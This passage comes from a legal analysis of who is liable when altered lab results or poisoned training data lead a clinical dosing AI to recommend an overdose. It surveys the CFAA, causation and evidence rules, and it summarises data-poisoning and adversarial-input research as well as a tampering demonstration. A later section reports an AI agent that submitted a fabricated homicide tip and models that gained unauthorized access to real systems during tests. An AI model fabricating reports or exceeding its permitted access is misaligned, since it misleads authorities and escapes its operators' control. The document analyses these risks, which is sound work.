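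If the patient can't claim under the 1987 Act, negligence law is the main alternative. The Act also has no equivalent of the EU's new rule on missing updates, so a vendor can defend itself by showing that the defect did not exist when it supplied the product, even if it could have fixed the problem remotely the next day.

In January 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges and lawyers that explains how English private law applies to new technology, published a draft statement on liability for AI harms. According to the draft, an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be liable. Courts must therefore trace the harm to a person or company, mostly through ordinary negligence rules, which the taskforce considers flexible enough. The taskforce's statements do not bind courts, although judges have relied on an earlier one about cryptocurrency.

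The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, is less confident that existing rules are enough. In its July 2025 discussion paper on AI, it warned of liability gaps, where an AI system causes harm but no person is legally responsible. It has also taken on a review of the 1987 Act, including whether the Act suits digital products and AI.

Northern Ireland still follows some EU product law under its post-Brexit arrangements, and CMS's *Transposition Time* explains that it must implement the new directive by December 9, 2026. Patients there will then be able to bring strict liability claims for harm caused by a cloud-based dosing tool, whereas patients in the rest of the UK may first have to persuade a court that software counts as goods.

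## The attacker's liability and whether the attack excuses the others

The intruder who changed the patient's creatinine from 3.0 to 1.0 committed a crime and at least one tort. Patients seldom collect damages from intruders, so the claims against the hospital, the records company and the vendor matter more. Each of those defendants will argue that the crime was the real cause of the bleed.

### Claims for deliberate harm

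Battery is the tort of intentionally causing harmful contact with another person's body, and the attacker doesn't have to touch the victim. Someone who poisons a cup of coffee commits battery when the victim drinks it, and an intruder who alters a test result so that a physician prescribes an overdose does much the same thing. The patient must prove that the intruder wanted to hurt someone or knew that injury was practically certain. Such intent is plausible if the intruder chose a patient who was about to receive a blood thinner. An intruder who changed numbers at random may not have known that anyone would be hurt, and the patient would then have to sue for recklessness or negligence.

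Section 310 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which covers deliberate falsehoods, may fit better. Section 311, which the patient could use against the records company, covers careless ones. Under section 310, someone who lies is liable for physical harm if the lie was likely to make somebody act in a way that endangered the victim, even if the victim never heard the lie. The physician relied on the false 1.0, and the patient was hurt.

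Neither claim requires a break-in, so a patient could also bring them against whoever planted the false dosing records in the poisoned-model variant. Battery would be difficult to prove because that person had no particular patient in mind and could not be sure any hospital would use a model trained on the records.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US statute against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It prohibits obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. It also prohibits knowingly transmitting information or code and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorization. *Title 18, § 1030* of the U.S. Code defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability of data" or of a program or system.

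Changing a 3.0 to a 1.0 impairs the integrity of data, so the intruder violated the damage provision even without copying any records. A first offense that impairs someone's medical care carries up to ten years in prison. The maximum rises to twenty years if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes serious bodily injury.

The CFAA also lets a person who suffers "damage or loss" sue the violator if the conduct involved one of five listed factors. The altered-result case involves two of them, impaired medical care and physical injury. The patient must sue within two years of the attack or of discovering the damage.

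The patient could still lose, because the statute defines damage as harm to data or systems, and loss mainly as the cost of dealing with an attack. Neither definition mentions bodily injury. Cooley's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* reads a 2021 Supreme Court decision as leaning toward limiting civil claims to "technological harms." In 2019, a Michigan federal court dismissed a patient's claim over medical records that federal agents had taken from a doctor's office. It did so partly because the patient had not alleged that anyone accessed the patient's own computer, according to internetcases' *Can a person bring a Computer Fraud and Abuse Act claim*.

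*Hains v. Adams* (2019) helps the patient more. A political aide had sought counseling after someone allegedly hacked the aide's online accounts. internetcases' summary, *Facebook hacking that causes emotional distress*, reports that the judge did not accept this distress as impaired medical care, which would require something like deleted or corrupted medical records. It also suggests that a hacker who changed prescription information might qualify. An altered creatinine result closely resembles that example.

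The hospital has an easier CFAA claim than the patient. Loss under the Act includes the cost of responding to an attack and assessing the damage, so the hospital could sue the intruder for the $300,000 it spent rechecking other patients' results.

The patient cannot use the CFAA against the other defendants. The statute bars civil claims for negligent design of software, which protects the vendor. In *Doe v. Dartmouth-Hitchcock* (2001), a psychiatrist in training read an acquaintance's medical records out of personal curiosity, and the acquaintance sued the hospital. The federal court in New Hampshire held that only the "violator" is liable under the CFAA. The judge thought that making the hospital pay for an employee's breach of its own rules would turn a law meant to protect the hospital's computers "on its head." The decision left open whether the hospital was liable under state law.

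### Attacks that involve no break-in

*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) points out that many attacks on AI don't require breaking into anything. It describes a hypothetical lender that invites the public to rate sample behaviors as risky or cautious, then trains a credit-scoring model on the ratings. Some teenagers submit thousands of pictures of skateboarders and rate them all as cautious. One of the teenagers, whose social media page is full of skateboarding pictures, gets a loan and defaults.

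The teenagers corrupted the model, but only by using the system as the lender had invited the public to. Calo and colleagues compare them with a gambler who found that pressing buttons in a particular order made a video poker machine pay out. A federal court refused to apply the CFAA to the gambler, who had not circumvented any security. Calo and colleagues found equally strong arguments for and against applying the CFAA to someone who defaces a stop sign so that a driverless car reads it as a speed limit. The marks could count as transmitted "information", but it seems a stretch to treat a change in the visible world like an attack on a server.

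In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) considered the poisoning of records from which a model learns drug doses. They thought a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) was plausible, with the false records as the transmitted code and the model as the damaged system. They thought altered images might qualify too.

Two of the same researchers later took a narrower view of how the law applies to altered images. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) argues that adding noise to an abnormal X-ray so that a model classifies it as normal probably breaks neither provision, because the attacker bypasses no barrier and the undamaged model will read the next X-ray as well as before. Poisoning changes the model itself, which they considered very likely to be damage.

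Courts have since narrowed the meaning of unauthorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a license-plate database in return for money had not exceeded authorized access, because he was allowed to use the database and only his purpose was improper. A Lawfare commentary describes the CFAA after this ruling as a trespass law, under which the basic wrong is to bypass a closed gate, though the Court did not fully settle what counts as a gate.

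A dataset that accepts records from anyone has no obvious barrier to access. In 2022, a federal appeals court held that collecting publicly available data from LinkedIn was not access without authorization, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains. But a curator may be able to bar a specific person. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes an earlier ruling that a company violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter.

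Hurston (2022), in *Carfax's computer crimes case proceeds*, reports that a Virginia federal judge dismissed a data company's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act claim because the company had never revoked the other side's permission to use its server. This could matter in the altered-result case if the intruder was a former contractor whose account the records company had left open.

These rulings on access don't settle whether poisoning is a crime, because the provision on transmitting harmful code doesn't require unauthorized access. Prosecutors would have to prove that the poisoner intended to damage a computer system, and that an invitation to contribute records did not authorize false ones. The lack of authorization should be easier to prove for dosing records than for opinions about skateboarders. Intent could be harder to prove if the poisoner gave the records to a curator and a vendor trained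 a model on them a year later.

Musser and colleagues advise against a new anti-hacking law for AI. They think malicious attacks are probably already illegal under other laws, and that a new offense could easily be too broad. An injured patient needs such a law less than prosecutors do, because claims for battery or deliberate falsehood don't depend on how the attacker got into the system.

### Why attackers rarely pay

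To collect $2,000,000 from the intruder, the patient must first identify them. Intruders often route their connections through other people's computers, so the records company's logs may lead only to another victim. If the intruder lives abroad, a foreign court may not enforce an American judgment. If the intruder is in the United States but has no savings, an insurer usually won't pay instead, because liability policies generally exclude deliberate harm.

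Some attackers work for governments. US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer in 2018 over WannaCry, malicious software that had disrupted British hospitals the year before, but charging someone in North Korea does not compensate the victims. Suing the government behind an attack is also difficult. In *Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2017), a Maryland resident alleged that Ethiopia had infected a home computer with spyware. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because foreign states are generally immune unless the entire tort happens in the United States.

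Even a defendant whose name and address are known may not respond to a lawsuit. A court opinion published by Justia describes a dental practice that accused a former supplier of breaking into its network and destroying patient records. The supplier and its two officers never answered the suit or came to the trial. The practice proved losses of $641,332.11, but a judgment against absent defendants can be hard to collect.

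### When a crime breaks the chain of responsibility

A superseding cause is a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. American courts once readily treated a later crime as a superseding cause. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910), a derailed tank car had spilled gasoline in a Louisville neighborhood. A man struck a match, and the explosion injured Watson. The man said he was lighting a cigar, but other evidence suggested that he meant to start a fire. Kentucky's highest court held that a careless railroad would be liable if the man caused the explosion by accident, but not if he acted maliciously, because the railroad did not have to anticipate such a crime.

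By that reasoning, a careless records company would be liable for the unit error but might not be for the altered result, even though the patient took the same overdose in both cases. Most courts have moved away from such a sharp distinction. In *Britton v. Wooten* (1991), a case about a fire in trash piled against a grocery store, Kentucky's own Supreme Court rejected a general rule that a third party's crime excuses the careless party.

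The American Law Institute's third restatement sets out the modern approach. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably gives somebody else an opportunity to do wrong. Under section 34, when an independent act also contributes to the harm, the defendant is liable only for harm resulting from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. A break-in therefore does not excuse someone who failed to install a lock that was necessary because of the danger of break-ins.

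*Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue Apartment Corp.* (1970) is a leading example. A Washington landlord had let an apartment building's security decline while assaults and robberies in its hallways increased, and an intruder attacked and robbed a tenant there. The federal appeals court held the landlord liable because the landlord knew of the danger and was the only party able to protect the shared areas. A patient has even less control over a laboratory's data feed than a tenant has over a building's shared areas.

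The superseding-cause defense is unlikely to succeed under Sections 19 and 34 in the altered-result case. Suppose a jury finds the records company careless for protecting an administrator's account with only a default password. A strong password is meant to keep intruders out, so the intrusion cannot excuse the company. If the jury instead finds that the company's security was reasonable, the negligence claim fails without the defense.

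The vendor has more room to argue. Suppose the jury decides that the dosing tool should have had a trend check, mainly because laboratories sometimes mislabel samples. The vendor could say that the risk that made its design unsafe was an accidental error, and that a deliberate alteration was a different risk. The patient would describe the risk more broadly, as a false creatinine value that leads to an overdose. The patient's description seems better, since a trend check works the same way whatever the reason for the false number. But this is a question on which juries can differ, and some states still use older tests that ask directly whether the crime was foreseeable. (In the EU, a third party's act does not reduce what the maker of a defective product owes the patient.)

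### The same attack in 2012 and in 2026

Suppose a hospital had used a similar dosing tool in 2012 and suffered the same attack. The defendants would say that hackers were known for stealing medical records, but that nobody had reported one changing a kidney test to cause an overdose. The patient could answer that HIPAA's Security Rule already required hospitals and their contractors to guard against improper alteration. That answer is fairly strong against the records company, whose business was carrying health data. It is weaker against the vendor, and a jury could reasonably have decided that the vendor did not need to anticipate forged results when it designed the dosing program.

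In August 2018, Christian Dameff, Maxwell Bland and colleagues at the University of California demonstrated nearly the same attack at Black Hat, a large security conference. In a test system, they intercepted laboratory results on their way to the medical record and changed them. They altered one patient's normal blood results to indicate a dangerous complication of diabetes. The attack was possible because messages in the standard format for laboratory results were often sent without encryption or any check on the sender.

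By 2026, that demonstration was eight years old and the FDA had recommended that devices verify incoming data, so a defendant would struggle to call the altered result unforeseeable. The patient has to show only that tampering with results in transit was a recognized danger, not that anyone predicted the particular intruder, test or drug. Poisoned data has also become harder to call unforeseeable. A vendor that trained a model in 2016 could plausibly say it had not considered planted dosing records, but by 2018 researchers had used such records to change a model's warfarin doses.

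The defendants can still point out that these were demonstrations and that documented injuries from deliberately altered results are hard to find. They can fairly argue that such injuries are therefore unlikely, which affects how much a careful company should spend on prevention, but this does little to show that the crime was a superseding cause.

The law also doesn't require perfect protection against foreseeable tampering. In 1982, somebody put cyanide in Tylenol capsules in the Chicago area and killed seven people, and federal regulators then required tamper-resistant packaging for such drugs. Four years later, a woman in New York died from another poisoned Tylenol capsule. Tampering was foreseeable by then, but in *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988) a federal judge still ruled for the maker because its package had several tamper-resistant features and exceeded the federal requirements.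 A vendor that verified signatures and checked trends could make a similar defense if a skilled intruder got past both.

### The objection that victims pay for the crime

The records company is also a victim. It may have lost customers and paid for a costly investigation, and it may have to pay a patient whom a criminal injured. Most people would not hold a burgled homeowner responsible for what the burglar did next. Companies may also become less willing to report attacks if each report invites a lawsuit.

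"Enabling Torts," a 1999 article by the Stanford law professor Robert Rabin, gave that name to cases in which one party carelessly provides another with the means or opportunity to cause harm, such as by leaving the keys in an unattended car. The category suggests an answer to the objection, which is that the records company pays because its own carelessness increased the danger to patients, while the intruder remains liable for the crime. The threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to influence an anonymous intruder in another country, but it may persuade a company to change a default password. If the company owes nothing, the patient, who could not have prevented the attack, usually bears the whole loss.

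The burgled homeowner is also a misleading comparison, because the homeowner was guarding their own belongings. A closer comparison is a pharmacy that leaves its drug cabinet open to the street, letting a stranger swap the contents of two bottles.

This answer fits negligence best, under which a company that took reasonable care pays nothing even if the attack succeeded. It fits strict product liability less well, since a careful vendor may still have to pay if a jury finds the design defective. In 2005, Michael Rustad and Thomas Koenig proposed a tort of negligent enablement of cybercrime, aimed at software makers that sell products with serious security flaws. American courts have not adopted it as a general rule. Musser and colleagues note that almost no cases produce a clear ruling on liability for security failings, so there is little evidence of how judges would apply Rabin's reasoning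 to software. If a court holds the enabler liable, it may still have to decide how much of the $2,000,000 to assign to the absent intruder.

### False data from AI agents

In 2026, an AI agent put false information into a police system, though no one had planned it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 the model reached a page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia. It filled in the tip form, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene.

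The page had no description to match. According to Anthropic's October 9 report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model was told not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions." The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it to investigators. Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and the police called the delay unacceptable.

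Anthropic had disclosed a more serious problem in July, when it said some of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In October, Anthropic said it had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior.

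Suppose a similar agent found a hospital web form for results from outside laboratories and entered an invented creatinine of 1.0 for a real patient, and the dosing tool then recommended the full dose. A battery claim would fail because no person intended any contact or knew it would happen. The CFAA's provision on transmitting harmful code would not apply either, because it requires intentional damage and no person intended any.

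The provision on unauthorized access also raises the question of whose access it was. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, decided in August 2026, a federal appeals court considered an AI assistant that shops on Amazon for its user. According to Ropes & Gray, the court treated the assistant as a tool and the user as the person who accessed Amazon's computers, partly because the user's own browser made the connection. The judges stressed that they were not creating a general rule for AI agents. If a developer's own servers instead send an agent to a hospital's website, a later court might well treat the developer as the one who gained access. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the developer intended the access.

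The remaining claim is negligence. The patient would argue that a careful developer blocks an agent from submitting forms before letting it act on randomly chosen live websites. Before July 2026, the developer might have replied that nobody expected an agent to invent evidence. After the publicity about the police tip, that reply would be much harder to believe. The hospital might also have been careless if its form accepted medical results from anyone, whereas the police had a filter that caught the false tip.

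In California, a developer can't defend itself by arguing that the agent was an independent actor whose decision broke the chain of causation, like the stranger with the match in *Watson*. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in its defense that the AI acted autonomously. The law also covers the vendor of the dosing tool and the hospital that uses it.

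AB 316 removes one defense but does not make anyone automatically liable. The patient must still prove carelessness or a defect. Defendants can still argue, among other things, that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another party was at fault. A California hospital could still blame the company whose agent entered the false creatinine, but the company could not defend itself by blaming the agent.

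## Proving that corrupted input caused the harm

A patient who shows that a defendant was careless or that a product was defective must also prove that the carelessness or defect caused the injury. The basic test, called cause in fact, is whether the injury would have happened anyway. In the altered-result case, the patient must show that the tool received false data, that the false data changed its recommendation, and that the changed recommendation led to the overdose and the bleed.

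In most states, each of these must be more likely than not. Duffourc and Gerke (2024) note in *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era* that a few states hold medical experts to a higher standard. A Pennsylvania court, for example, held that an expert who testified only in "more likely than not" terms had not met its standard.

The defendants hold most of the evidence.

| What the patient must prove | Main evidence | Who usually holds it |
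|---|---|---|
| The tool received false data | The laboratory's original result, copies of the messages sent through the feed, the tool's log of what it received | Hospital, records company, vendor |
| The false data changed the recommendation | The model version in use that day, its settings and other inputs, a rerun with the true value | Vendor |
| The recommendation changed the care and caused the injury | Order history, the physician's testimony, blood tests from the day of the bleed, a medical expert's opinion | Hospital, physician, patient's expert |

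### Rerunning the dosing tool with the true result

The patient may first learn of a problem when the doctors treating the bleed test the kidneys again and get a result near 3.0. American patients have a right to copies of their medical records, which would normally include the laboratory's original result of 3.0 but not the dosing tool's logs. If the vendor's log shows 1.0 for the same sample, the tool received false data.

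The mismatch doesn't show whose carelessness allowed the change. Suppose the records company left a default password on an administrator's account, but its access log shows that the intruder got in through an unknown software flaw. A better password would not have prevented the injury, so a claim based on the password fails. If the company kept no access log, the patient may never be able to show how the intruder got in.

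To prove that the false creatinine value changed the recommendation, an expert can rerun the version of the tool that was in use that day. The expert first enters the patient's age, weight, other drugs and the false creatinine of 1.0. If the tool again recommends the full dose, the expert has probably reproduced the original conditions. The expert then changes only the creatinine, to the true value of 3.0, and the tool recommends half as much. Since nothing else changed, the false creatinine explains the difference.

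The rerun needs the old version because the vendor updates the tool every month. A newer version might include a trend check and recommend no dose for the 1.0. Some AI systems, especially language models, can also give different answers to the same input, so the expert would have to run each value many times. A full dose in 98 of 100 runs with the 1.0 and in 3 of 100 with the 3.0 would be convincing. If the counts were 60 and 45, the tool might well have recommended the full dose even with the 3.0.

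### From the recommendation to the bleed

The physician can testify that they would have approved the smaller dose if the tool had recommended it, but a physician who is also a defendant has a reason to blame the tool. The order history is more reliable evidence. If the physician had accepted 190 of the last 200 recommendations to reduce a dose, a jury could reasonably conclude that they would have accepted one in this case.

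The defense will then point out that some patients bleed even on the correct dose. Suppose studies show that 2% of similar patients have a severe bleed on the correct dose and 6% on double that dose. Of the patients who bleed after the double dose, the share who bleed because of the overdose is roughly

(6% − 2%) ÷ 6% = 67%

That is enough to make the overdose the probable cause. If the risk on the double dose were only 3%, the share would be 33%, and the patient would lose on these figures alone. Evidence about the individual patient can change the result. A blood sample showing a very high level of the drug on the day of the bleed would help the patient, while an undiagnosed stomach ulcer would give the defense another explanation.

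### Deaths during ransomware attacks

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organization's computers until it pays. Three deaths during ransomware attacks on health services led to investigations or lawsuits over causation. These cases raise the same question as those about corrupted data, which is what would otherwise have happened, but they involved missing data and unavailable care rather than altered data, and none involved an AI recommendation.

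In September 2020, ransomware disabled systems at Düsseldorf's University Hospital, and an ambulance took a 78-year-old woman with an aortic aneurysm to Wuppertal instead. She waited an extra hour for treatment and died. News reports called hers the first known death from a cyberattack, and prosecutors in Cologne opened a negligent homicide investigation. *On That Dusseldorf Hospital Ransomware Attack and the Resultant Death* (Schneier, 2020) describes the evidence, which included an autopsy, consultations with medical professionals and a minute-by-minute timeline. *Fact check* (Pressman, 2020) reports that the chief prosecutor, Markus Hartmann, concluded that "the delay was of no relevance to the final outcome" because her condition was so severe that she would have died at either hospital.

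In TechTarget's *Potential ransomware-related death still under investigation*, Christoph Hebbecker, a prosecutor in Hartmann's office, said more cautiously that a causal link "could not be established." The difference would matter in a civil suit. If the woman would have died anyway, a claim for her death fails under any standard of proof. If there was a 60% chance that prompt treatment would have saved her, prosecutors could not have proved homicide, but an American jury could have awarded damages.

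The evidence of causation was stronger in the suit against Springhill Medical Center in Alabama. Teiranni Kidd gave birth there in July 2019 during a ransomware attack. Her daughter had severe brain damage and died the following year. According to the Associated Press (2021), the suit alleged that failed electronic devices kept a doctor from monitoring the baby properly. *A Death Due to Ransomware* (Schneier, 2021) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the heart monitor's readings no longer appeared on the large screen at the nurses' station. The obstetrician, Katelyn Parnell, wrote in one text that "this was preventable" and told the nurse manager in another that she would have performed a caesarean if she had seen the readout.

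Those texts are unusually good evidence of how the missing data changed the care, because Parnell wrote them before any lawsuit. A jury would still have had to decide whether a caesarean would have come in time, since the umbilical cord was around the baby's neck. According to the Associated Press' *Suit blames baby's death on cyberattack at Alabama hospital*, the hospital blamed the doctor, saying she knew about the attack, and she denied doing anything that hurt the baby.

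McGee (2024) reports in *Hospital Allegedly Skirting Ransomware Death Suit Settlement* that the Springhill case settled on April 15, 2024, two weeks before the trial date, so no jury decided it. A month later, Kidd's lawyers asked the court to enforce the settlement, saying the hospital was refusing to pay without new terms. Rachel Rose, a lawyer who was not involved, suggested to McGee that other such deaths may not have led to lawsuits because causation is hard to prove.

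In June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025) reports more than 11,000 delayed outpatient and elective appointments. A patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the attack. The hospital's safety investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result, according to The Independent's *Patient death at London hospital linked to cyber attack on NHS*. Pharmacy Business' *UK health officials say patient's death partially down to cyberattack* (2025) notes that the hospital did not name the other factors.

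Safety investigations aim to prevent further incidents, not to decide liability, so a contributing factor they identify is not necessarily a legal cause. The family would need an expert to say what a prompt result would have changed. In *Wilsher*, the House of Lords ordered the new trial because too much oxygen was only one of several possible causes of the baby's blindness, and the trial judge had not properly decided which was responsible. English courts are more generous to claimants if several factors combined to cause a single injury and the defendant's carelessness contributed materially to it.

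In a ransomware attack, everyone soon knows that data is missing, and the dispute is about what doctors would have done with it. When a result has been altered, it may be weeks before anyone notices, and the logs may be gone by then. But if the records survive, the patient can compare the altered result with the true one, and the dose given with the dose the true result would have led to. The families in the ransomware cases could not make such a comparison.

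### Why the poisoned model is harder to prove

In the poisoned-model variant, the tool already had the correct creatinine of 3.0, so rerunning it with that value produces the same full-dose recommendation. This shows that the model is dangerous but not why. To show that the planted records were responsible, the expert needs a model trained without them.

Testing whether planted records caused the harm by retraining the model without them requires the vendor's training data as it stood at the time, the training software and its settings, and enough computing power. Training usually involves random choices, so two models trained on identical records can differ. An expert might therefore train five models with the planted records and five without. If all of the poisoned models recommend a full dose for the patient and none of the clean ones do, the planted records very probably caused the error.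 If the clean models make the same mistake, the vendor may have had too few records of patients with failing kidneys.

A patient would have to show that poisoning changed their own dose, not just doses in general. In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar and colleagues describe an attack that changed the doses of a tenth of the patients by 359%. They also point out that developers build AI systems from a mix of open-source and commercial parts. A vendor may take a model from academic researchers, convert it to run on different software and put it on a rented cloud server, and it can be hard to establish which part failed.

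The patient can avoid much of this burden of proof by choosing the claim carefully. In a product liability suit against the vendor, the rerun shows that the tool recommends a dangerous dose for a patient with a creatinine of 3.0, whatever the reason. The claim against the physician doesn't depend on the training data either. The patient needs to prove poisoning mainly when suing the dataset's curator or the person who planted the records. Duffourc and Gerke warn that if an AI system's reasoning is opaque, it may be impossible to link a harmful output to anyone who is legally responsible.

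### Obtaining evidence in the United States

Discovery is the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other and question witnesses under oath. The patient can also subpoena outsiders such as the dataset's curator. The vendor will probably object that its model is a trade secret, and a judge can then let only the patient's experts examine it. Steven Teppler, a cybersecurity lawyer, told McGee that suits over hospital cyberattacks will involve nearly the same demands as data-breach class actions, which he called "intrusively comprehensive."

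These demands are useless if the logs are gone. A company must preserve relevant data once it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains that under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can act on lost data only if the company should have preserved it, the company failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and nobody can restore or replace it. If the vendor's system deletes input logs after 30 days and the patient's lawyer first writes on day 45, the vendor has probably done nothing wrong, unless the hospital had reported the bleed earlier and a lawsuit was already likely.

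If losing the logs hurts the patient's case, the judge can order measures to offset the harm, such as letting the patient tell the jury that the logs are missing. The vendor must have meant to deprive the patient of the logs before the judge can instruct jurors to assume that they would have hurt the vendor's case. Allman (2020) quotes a description of this "intent to deprive" test as the biggest change in the 2015 version of the rule. Before then, several federal appeals courts allowed this instruction even for careless losses. *Rule 37(e)* (2015) notes that the law on physical evidence did not change, so a hospital that carelessly threw away the patient's blood sample might face a harsher penalty than one that carelessly deleted the electronic result.

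Judges can infer intent from conduct. In *Moody v. CSX Transportation* (2017), a railroad went more than four years without checking whether it had properly saved the files from a train's event recorder after an accident. A federal judge in New York ruled that the failure was so hard to explain that it supported a finding of intent.

Many malpractice suits are in state courts, some of which penalize the careless loss of evidence more heavily than the federal rule does. Some states also let people sue separately over destroyed evidence. The federal rule does not affect those claims, according to the drafting committee's note, which is reproduced on the legal blog e-Discovery Team.

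### Inferring negligence from the accident itself

Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself," a jury can sometimes infer a breach of duty from the accident itself, without knowing exactly what went wrong. Duffourc and Gerke list the conditions for applying it to a health care provider's AI. The provider must have had exclusive control of the system, the injury must be of a kind that doesn't usually happen without negligence, the patient must not have been at fault, and the provider must be better placed than the patient to explain the accident.

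The doctrine would probably not apply in the altered-result case, even though the patient was not at fault and knows less than any of the defendants. The hospital, the records company and the vendor each controlled part of the system, and patients on blood thinners sometimes bleed without anyone's negligence.

In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendectomy with an injured shoulder, and the California Supreme Court allowed an inference of carelessness against the doctors and nurses as a group. Courts have been reluctant to extend that reasoning to separate companies. The inference also helps prove only carelessness, so the patient would still have to show that the false creatinine led to the bleed.

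### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

Courts in many European countries give parties much less access to each other's files than American courts do. Article 9 of the new EU product liability directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), narrows that gap. Once a patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it has, within limits that protect trade secrets and keep disclosure proportionate. The laboratory's figure of 3.0 and the hospital's record of a full dose should meet that standard.

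Under recital 42, a defendant may have to create documents by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. A list of every creatinine value the tool received that week would qualify. Rerunning the model, or training a new one on clean data, would produce new evidence, so a court might not order the vendor to do it. Article 9 also lets a defendant request evidence from the patient, but it doesn't cover companies outside the lawsuit. A patient who sues only the vendor would need to use national law to get the records company's logs.

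If the vendor fails to disclose the evidence it must, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the tool was defective. Unlike an American patient seeking the harshest sanctions under Rule 37(e), the European patient doesn't have to prove that the vendor intended to hide anything. But a vendor that deleted its logs before the claim could argue that they were no longer at its disposal.

Recital 46 partly closes that gap by extending the presumption of a defect to products that lack the means to log information about their operation, where EU or national law requires such logging. It doesn't clearly cover a product whose vendor built a working log and then erased the entries.

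The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the harm, such as a glass bottle exploding in normal use. Recommending a full dose for a patient whose creatinine is shown on the screen as 3.0 might qualify. The full dose in the altered-result case would not, because the tool calculated correctly from the number it received.

The court also presumes that a defect caused the injury if the patient has proved the defect and the injury is typical of it. According to recital 47, courts should judge whether an injury is typical mainly from similar cases, which are still scarce for corrupted medical data.

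Article 10(4) is the most important provision for the poisoned-model variant. If proving the defect or the causal link is excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, the patient only has to show that the defect or link is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complexity, and adds that patients don't have to explain how an AI system works to show this difficulty. This could spare the patient from having to train ten models. A patient whose own logs plainly show a 3.0 turning into a 1.0 would find it harder to claim excessive difficulty, but would also have less need for the provision.

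The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. A vendor that kept the old model could rerun it and show that it recommends the correct dose. The presumptions apply only to product liability claims, so a patient who accuses the hospital of careless monitoring must rely on national rules of evidence.

### Which records the law requires

In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues urged researchers to "architect for forensics," because developers were not building machine learning systems with later investigations in mind. They recommended logging, alerts when a system is under attack, and plans for response and recovery. They mainly wanted to help identify and prosecute attackers, but the same logs would help an injured patient show that corrupted input caused the harm.

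American law requires some of these records. Laboratories must be able to retrieve their test reports for at least two years, which should preserve the 3.0. HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information, but doesn't list what each log must contain. The FDA recommends that connected devices log security events in a form that investigators can use. None of these rules clearly requires the vendor to keep a record of every creatinine value its tool receives and the model version that processed it.

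Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help identify risks and monitor how the system works, but the article expressly requires a record of input data only for certain biometric systems. A dosing tool's log might therefore record that the tool made a recommendation but omit the 1.0. Article 12 is one of the postponed high-risk rules, so the presumption in recital 46 has little application for now. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require many other connected products, possibly including the records company's feed software, to record access to data and changes to it.

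Each entry in a useful log for the dosing tool would need the value, its unit and source, the time, the model version, the recommendation and the physician's response. At 2 kilobytes per entry, a hospital with 4,000 orders a year would need about 8 megabytes of storage a year, less than a few phone photos take up. Keeping a copy of every model version and its training data would take far more space, and a patient harmed by a poisoned model would need both.

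## How damages are divided and shifted by contract and insurance

Suppose the patient in the altered-result case wins, and the jury assigns 50% of the fault to the attacker, 25% to the records company, 15% to the vendor and 10% to the physician. These shares are invented and assume the chart showed an earlier creatinine of 3.0, since otherwise the physician would probably not be at fault. The attacker cannot pay, so $1,000,000 of the $2,000,000 loss has no obvious payer. The law on dividing damages determines whether the patient or the other defendants bear that half, and contracts and insurance can then shift the cost again.

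### Five ways to divide $2,000,000

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share of the damages. If the jury assigns part of the fault to the attacker, the records company owes 25% of the $2,000,000, or $500,000, the vendor owes $300,000, and the clinician owes $200,000. The patient recovers $1,000,000 and bears the remaining $1,000,000.

Some courts apply several liability but don't let careless defendants reduce their shares by assigning fault to a criminal. Without the criminal's share, the others add up to only 50%, so each one doubles. The records company owes $1,000,000, the vendor $600,000 and the clinician $400,000, and the patient recovers the full $2,000,000.

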